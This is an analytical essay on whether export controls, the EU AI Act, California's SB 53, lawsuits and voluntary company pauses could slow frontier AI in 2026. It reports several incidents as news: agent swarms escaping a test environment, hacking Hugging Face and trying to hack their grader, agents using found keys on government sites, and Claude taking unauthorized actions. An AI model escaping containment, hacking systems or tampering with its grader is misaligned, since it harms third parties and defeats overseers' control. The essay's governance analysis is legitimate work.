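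Growth in compute could slow even without government controls. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it, because companies have to build data centers, then power plants, then chip factories. In its projection, a trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030. A control that reduced a company's growth to the same pace would add no further delay, so the effect of any control depends on how fast compute would have grown without it.

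The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of its predictions on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families explained about 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they do not consider the test decisive.

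The assumption that only compute limits research is more doubtful. It rules out a feedback loop in which AI researchers speed up progress on a fixed supply of chips. The paper's appendix adds labor to the model, which shortens the delay. Suppose r is 1, labor and experimental compute contribute equally to research, and both had been growing at the same rate. If compute growth then halves while labor keeps growing as before, the horizon grows at 62.5% of its old rate, and the 28 months become 45 rather than 56. If AI also doubles the growth rate of research labor, the 28 months become 32.

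Data from 2026 make the original estimates look out of date. By November, the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months and had reached about a work week for recent models. One-month tasks are about two doublings beyond that, so models would complete them in mid-2027 at the November rate and in early 2028 at half that rate. The slowdown would therefore delay them by about seven months, rather than the four years that once seemed likely. This comparison is rough because METR's tasks changed in the meantime.

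The faster trend is also evidence against the model. If the horizon grows in proportion to compute, compute must also have started growing almost twice as fast. More likely, AI was doing more of the research, as METR concluded was happening at Anthropic, or companies had moved compute to reinforcement learning, where it was more effective. A shortage of chips would still slow both, since AI systems doing research run on chips and need more of them to test ideas.

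### How far China is behind

In the model, having fewer chips has a different effect from having a slower-growing supply. If two countries' compute quadruples every year and one always has a tenth as much as the other, it will stay about 20 months behind, the time it takes for compute to grow tenfold. If the controls also slow the growth of that country's compute, the lag will increase every year.

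The real gap has been shorter. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the best American models. But the same gap in months can mean a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up. When the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every seven months, a model seven months behind could complete tasks half as long as the leader's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, its tasks are about a quarter as long.

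These comparisons use only released models. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap may be larger when those are included, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

It is unclear how much of the gap between American and Chinese AI companies the controls caused. American companies have more money and had a head start, which may explain some of it. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The controls began before ChatGPT was released, so there is no earlier period of similar competition to compare against.

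Chinese companies have several ways to keep up with fewer chips, the most general of which is to use better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, somewhat faster than the estimate Carlsmith cites. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 22 months, not 27, to match the leader's current model. Researchers publish many of their methods, so a follower can adopt them without repeating the failed experiments. This helps the follower reach the leader's earlier position, but the leader can use the same methods on more chips.

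Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, is another shortcut. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Learning from good answers takes much less compute than discovering how to produce them, and chip controls do nothing to prevent distillation. But it requires access to the stronger model, so if American companies released their best models later or to fewer customers, Chinese companies that rely on distillation would be delayed too.

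Renting AI chips in data centers abroad was probably the largest gap in the controls until November 2026. It is too early to know how well the new rule will work, because it depends on what an exporter knows about a data center's customers, and a customer can conceal its identity by renting through a company registered elsewhere. Existing arrangements could also continue until February.

Making chips in China is a slower but more lasting way around the controls. Huawei designs AI processors, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make fairly advanced chips with older ASML machines by printing each layer several times, though this costs more and ruins more chips. Chinese companies have also relied on foreign factories. In 2024 TSMC cut off a Chinese customer after analysts found a TSMC-made part in a Huawei processor. The United States now tells factories to presume that an advanced chip is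 for a data center unless there is good evidence that it isn't, and the November rule narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption.

### Slowing a rival

If American companies are ahead, holding back Chinese companies does not directly change when someone first builds AGI. It could bring that date slightly closer, because TSMC can make only a limited number of chips, and those that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American buyers.

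The controls could still help to delay AGI if American companies used their lead to slow down. A company seven months ahead of its Chinese rivals could in principle pause for several months and stay ahead of them. But the AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that the leading company was two months or less ahead of its nearest competitor, which was probably also American. If the leader paused alone, that competitor would overtake it long before a Chinese company caught up, so the American companies would have to slow down together to use the seven months.

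The controls may also intensify the race. Officials in Beijing have good reason to see them as an attempt to keep China permanently behind, which makes them less likely to trust an American proposal for a joint slowdown. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) notes Huang's argument that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Nvidia would profit from those sales, but Beijing also seems worried about dependence, since it held back approved H200s while Chinese companies were short of computing power.

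Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of controlling compute. If China builds its own supply chain, the United States will no longer be able to limit Chinese AI by refusing to sell chips. A future agreement to slow AI would also be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to track chips from Chinese factories as well as from TSMC. But until China can make enough of its own chips, the controls leave it with less compute while AI is improving quickly. American officials are therefore accepting less influence later in return for a larger lead now, and whether that is wise depends on how soon AGI arrives.

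## Laws on frontier models in Europe and California

Export controls restrict foreign buyers, so a government that wants to slow its own AI companies needs a law that applies to them. The European Union and California both have laws on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, but neither law requires a company to get permission to train one. The laws mainly govern how companies test their models, what they disclose and, in Europe, whether they may sell them.

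### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act sets basic duties for all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

A common way to estimate training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

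Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that the model uses for each token, or word fragment, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It was one of the most competitive models of its time but used about a third of the compute that triggers the presumption.

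A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. The developer of a designated model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. This work takes staff and money, but developers can do much of it while the model trains, so it probably adds little to the time between models.

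These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, as Anthropic had by September 2026, 3% would be just under $2 billion. Losing the European market would probably cost more and leave the company less money for its next model, but it could still train and sell that model in the United States.

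### Whether internal tests count as research

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organizations during tests.

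Lawyers have disagreed since at least October about whether the Act covers such incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the Commission's first inquiries that month. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

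The text gives the Commission some support. Developers must assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use, and this duty would have little effect if the law did not apply before release. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", though that phrase describes planned trials and poorly fits agents that escaped from a closed test. The Commission's case is probably strongest for models that were already on sale, because their developers already had continuing duties. If the exemption covers everything a company does with an unreleased model, the Commission could not act against a company that had built AGI until the company tried to sell it.

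### California's two bills

California came closer to regulating training itself. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

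Experts convened by Newsom then wrote a report that emphasized transparency. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to include the report's findings (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, after Congress failed to block state AI laws (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
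|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Before training | Write a safety plan, guard against theft and be able to shut the model down | No duty tied to a particular training run, but large developers must publish a general safety framework |
| Before release | Test for critical harm and withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a transparency report by the day of release |
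| After an incident | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 could have delayed a model. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, its developer could not have used it for anything except training and evaluating that model. This would apparently have ruled out using it to help build its successor. The state attorney general could also have asked a court to enforce the rules. But the developer would have been the first to judge whether the risk was unreasonable, and companies under pressure to compete tend to judge their own products leniently.

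Under SB 53, the state cannot block a model's release. A large developer's transparency report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and describe any outside involvement in them, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents this as a way to gather evidence for later rules "without freezing" the technology.

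SB 53 could still affect timing if a company's safety framework commits it to stop training when a model reaches a certain capability, because breaking that commitment could lead to a fine. But a $1 million fine is only 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run, and the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The reporting rule has a gap as well. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that hacks another company without hurting anyone.

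About 23 months passed between the introduction of California's SB 1047 and the day the state's SB 53 took effect. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the length of the tasks that models could complete would have grown about 40-fold in that time.

### Federal law and the states

The United States has no comparable federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. The administration has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves.

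Members of Congress have since tried to combine federal rules with limits on state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

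In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents. One of the bill's aims is to set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that US senators discussed a draft bill in September that would give the government the stronger power to stop the release of certain models it considered unsafe, though companies could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. The senators had not published its text.

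Congress had passed none of these proposals by the midterm elections in November. Democrats won control of both chambers and may be more willing to regulate, but any bill not passed by early January will have to be reintroduced. SB 53 remains in force in the meantime.

### Gains after training

The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the Californian threshold is 10^26. At the utilization rate Epoch AI assumes, 100,000 H100 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days. Both laws count fine-tuning as well as the initial training run, and California's SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by moving compute from one stage of training to another.

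Neither law counts the compute used to run a finished model. The thousands of agents that OpenAI ran to solve the Navier–Stokes problem would not have added to the model's training total. A company can also give a model better tools or more time to reason. If such changes improved a model as much as ten times the training compute would, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 but stay below the European threshold.

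Better algorithms have a similar effect. Each year they let companies train more capable models below a fixed threshold, even if nobody tries to evade it. The same is true of the compute allowance in the American chip rule.

The usual reply is that regulators use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. A company can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. The Commission may also change its threshold, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. This answers most of the objection if officials act on what they find. But at the pace of late 2026, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about tenfold between annual reviews.

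### Models that stay inside a company

A rule that takes effect at release has little effect on when AGI arrives if companies use their best models to build the next ones. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months and a regulator delays each release by three months. If the company uses each model for research as soon as it is ready, the public gets every model three months late, but the company still finishes the next one on schedule. The company may even move faster, because computers that would have served customers are free for experiments.

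The AI Act largely does not cover companies' internal use of AI to do AI research. According to its preamble, a company that uses a model only internally has not put it on the market, as long as the model is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. METR concluded that AI research done by AI was probably the main reason for Anthropic's faster progress in 2026.

California's law does better because it can apply long before a model is released. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that it covers any developer that has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. Large developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. Officials can learn about a dangerous model while it is still inside the company, but SB 53 doesn't let them stop the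 company from using it. Some proposals would fill that gap by requiring a waiting period before a new model may do AI research.

Another option is to regulate companies instead of models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The rules would apply to developers based on a measure such as annual spending on AI research, and could cover their security, internal models and use of AI in research. A company could not escape the rules by training a smaller model or delaying a release.

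A poor choice of trigger could leave out important developers. SB 53 partly follows this approach, but its stricter duties depend on revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A spending trigger would have covered it, but not a small company that copied its methods cheaply. Covering the right companies would delay AGI only if the rules also limited what those companies could build.

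### The lawsuit to halt development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or deploying new frontier models (Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). No legislature had imposed such a ban.

The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a court can forbid business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits consider unlawful. Two are recursive self-improvement and developing AGI or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and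 systems that can escape their developers' control.

No statute bans developing AGI, so the nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of the community. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the escape of hundreds of OpenAI agents in July and warnings from the companies' leaders, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

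The nonprofits must first show that they have a right to sue. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna. A private plaintiff suing over a public nuisance must usually also show an injury that the general public does not share.

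Choosing a remedy is harder, because judges normally fit an order to the harm. The hacks are good evidence that companies need more secure tests, but a court could order those without stopping all development. Amodei's 25% estimate is about the future of AI as a whole, and does not show that a particular company's next model will injure anyone in California. The companies can also argue that the legislature considered these dangers when it passed SB 53 and chose disclosure over a ban. That argument would not make everything they do lawful, but California judges sometimes decline unfair competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy.

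A final ruling could take many years. Another public nuisance suit, which California counties and cities brought against paint companies over lead paint in 2000, did not settle until 2019. A judge could order a temporary halt much sooner, but would have to weigh the nonprofits' chance of winning against the enormous cost to the companies. Even a complete victory would bind only the defendants. If Chinese companies are about seven months behind, they could reach the present frontier in about that time and then pass it.

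State attorneys general have an easier path, since they don't have to prove an injury of their own. Most have asked for less than a complete halt:

- Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report the attorney general's view that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology.
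- Eight states sued OpenAI in October. They want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).
- California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face hack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to order safer practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces the same problem.

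The eight states' condition could amount to a ban on self-improving models, because nobody yet has a reliable way to meet it. After Florida filed its motion, which was still pending in mid-November, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but the timing alone does not prove that it caused the pause.

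Antitrust law can also discourage companies from slowing down together. In September a group of plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Congress could remove this legal risk by requiring or authorizing a joint slowdown. Without such a law, a company faces less legal risk if it slows down alone, because this part of antitrust law applies to agreements between competitors.

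## Voluntary restraint by AI companies in 2026

Some AI companies began restricting themselves while lawmakers and judges considered whether to impose limits. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training, and six companies signed a safety agreement at the White House. Most of the companies' promises concerned safeguards rather than slowing AI development.

### The employees' statement

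In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a cofounder of Google DeepMind. So did John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, who had cast the deciding vote to release ChatGPT early.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case people later needed them. They did not ask anyone to slow down. AI companies thought they might be close to automating that research, and progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. But no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and nobody had a way to coordinate a slowdown.

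The 2023 letter called for a pause first and left the problem of verification for later. The 2026 signatories put verification first, which made their statement much easier to sign because employees could support it while continuing to build new models. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Ilya Sutskever, who also signed, thought the effort would work only if it was international and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

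### The Hugging Face attack and the first pauses

The same month, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm also tried to hack the grader that scored its work.

OpenAI halted development of its models after the attack became public, but had resumed by late August, when it was training the model that would solve the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Mills and Sabin (2026), Anthropic also stopped some of its training after Claude took unauthorized actions. The company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules.

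OpenAI paused again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes what the company's agents did while searching federal websites over the summer. At the Department of Education, they found keys meant for software developers and used them to gather data, all of which turned out to be public. They also took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

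These pauses did interrupt OpenAI's work, but only so that it could fix specific problems. OpenAI decided what counted as a sufficient fix and when it had made one, and it had no obligation to go more slowly afterward.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei argued for more lasting restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, and gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. It had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but Amodei feared that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but milder incidents, and that each should act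 as if the attack had been its own.

He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei's precedent was banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
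- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally risky.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. This was the only binding part of the plan, and it did not limit the speed of development. Evaluators can report that a company has broken a promise to slow down, but they cannot stop a training run. Still, the 2023 proposal lacked any such check, which was one of its main weaknesses.

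Sam Altman also called for a slowdown that month. He told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, and said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter while setting up an AI company, signed a much milder document at the end of September.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Musk signed for xAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls and audits that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

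1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

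The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the accord is not legally binding and does not limit how fast they develop AI. A company could satisfy all four layers while training larger models as fast as it could buy the chips. Huang's signature is a hint that Nvidia expected no such limit, since it earns more when the other five companies buy more computing power.

The third layer is also weaker than Amodei's proposal. An outside auditor might visit once a year and read the documents the company provides, while an embedded evaluator would be there when something went wrong. Amodei still regards the accord as a step in the same direction.

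Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. A few days earlier he had ruled out "putting on brakes" because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports differing interpretations of the accord. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if the matter were settled. The accord allows for the possibility of later laws, so both interpretations fit the text.

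### Anthropic's measures of November 30

Two months later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was slowing part of its own work. The company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to research more capable ones, and would hold back general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

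| Measure | What Anthropic stopped | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of at least six weeks | Pretraining its next frontier model | Run smaller experiments and improve its methods |
| 14-day wait | Using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Use that model for safety research, and older models for any research |
| Hold on general releases | Offering new frontier models to the public | Sell its current models and use new ones internally |

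Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that train and run its models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay did not follow a particular incident. Anthropic might extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

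The 14-day wait comes closest to a limit on speed, because it keeps a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives people two weeks to study it first. But Anthropic adopted the wait as an experiment, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The forecaster Eli Lifland expects the wait to delay the automation of AI research by weeks if Anthropic keeps it up, and the pretraining delay to make a difference of only days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

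Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants legislation that includes risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a power to block dangerous models. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, which neither the AI Act nor SB 53 fully requires. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic's measures apply only to Anthropic, which can drop them.

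### OpenAI's reply

Altman and Brockman responded within hours with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

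In *Today's AI safety posts*, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) writes that Amodei worries more about how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how much smarter than people it should become. A limit on how intelligent AI can become would not slow anyone down until a model came close to it. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

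They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn) / n)

Here p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. If it always gives the correct token a 50% chance, its perplexity is 2, so lower is better.

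Perplexity has much the same weakness as the compute thresholds in the European and Californian laws. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that it misses much of what a model gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare across companies. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because the company calculated them on its private code, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026).

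Altman had recently briefed OpenAI's staff on three pacing proposals that the industry was discussing. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that the companies will find it difficult to agree.

### Why the companies acted

Sincere concern is the simplest explanation for Anthropic's delay. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before he had a company to promote. The delay also looks likely to weaken Anthropic's competitive position. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is two months ahead, as the AI Futures Project estimated early in the year, a complete six-week stop would use up more than two-thirds of its lead.

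Investors did not seem to mind the delay, however. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, and its shares rose on the news less than two weeks later, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise is not evidence of Amodei's motives, but it suggests that shareholders did not expect the delay to cost the company much. A leading company can even benefit if its warnings persuade everyone to slow down equally, because it keeps its lead and spends less to defend it.

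Sincerity and self-interest are hard to tell apart because both can lead to the same behavior. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if a less careful rival does. Anthropic should then ask everyone to slow down but refuse to stop alone, which is roughly what it has done. A company that cared only about profit might do the same. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is the more careful company, which its leaders have a strong incentive to believe whether or not it is true.

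Critics often suspect regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A company with billions in revenue can afford testing, audits and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. Small companies also have some reason to feel shut out, because in August the White House discussed a voluntary framework for frontier models with the large companies but kept it private. The smaller companies were unhappy about this (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

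But some of Amodei's proposals don't look like attempts at regulatory capture. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points. A company that wanted to protect its position would more likely ask for a single national standard and immunity for anyone who met it. A 14-day wait also wouldn't burden a start-up that is not at the frontier.

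Amodei says he is preparing for legislation and describes Anthropic's measures as first steps toward following the law he has proposed. Lawmakers can more easily require something that a large company already does, and the new Congress meets in January, when the delay could end. But voluntary steps can also make a law seem unnecessary, whatever Amodei intends. Trump and Sacks treated the accord as evidence that the companies could govern themselves.

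### Whether companies should set their own pace

The political scientist Dave Karpf objects that AI companies should not set their own pace. Even a sincere executive answers to shareholders, while most people who would bear the consequences of a mistake have no vote. Basu notes that on the day companies signed the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed warnings from their own staff months before the first hacks. Lifland also doubts that companies can accurately weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. He would let the government block models, though he expects many problems with how it would use that power.

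Amodei agrees that a law is necessary but thinks companies can improve one another's behavior in the meantime through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom chose it because of a particular responsible practice. Amodei asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down which practice influenced their choice. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

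This is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research or giving evaluators access. But a slowdown makes a company less attractive to many of the same people, because researchers often want to work on the best models and customers want to buy them. Anthropic tried restraint in 2022 by holding back the first Claude, and OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

The events of 2026 don't show whether Anthropic influenced other companies. The signatories of the White House accord endorsed outside evaluators soon after Anthropic had committed to them, but widely publicized hacks had put pressure on every company. OpenAI's statement came hours after Amodei's second essay, but Pachocki had proposed shared limits the week before, and OpenAI had paused training twice by September.

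Amodei also admits a tension in the strategy, since a company has more influence over its competitors when it leads, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off. He argues that Anthropic draws others into a race toward superintelligence as well as a race toward safety, and that even its own standards are far too low. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice mainly to improve their chances of being hired.

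### How to recognize a real slowdown

Outsiders probably couldn't detect a six-week delay from the performance of Anthropic's models. Suppose the company had made no progress at all in that time. With task lengths doubling every 3.6 months, six weeks is worth a factor of

2^(1.4 / 3.6) ≈ 1.3

Its best model would therefore handle tasks about 25% shorter than it otherwise would have. That difference is far too small to notice, because a decision about how to count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon more than 20-fold.

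The announced dates are not enough either, because only Anthropic knows when it would have started without the new safety standard. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later training stages anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Investors could also sue a listed company that misled them. These risks should deter an outright lie, but would do less to stop a company from presenting an ordinary gap between training runs as a sacrifice.

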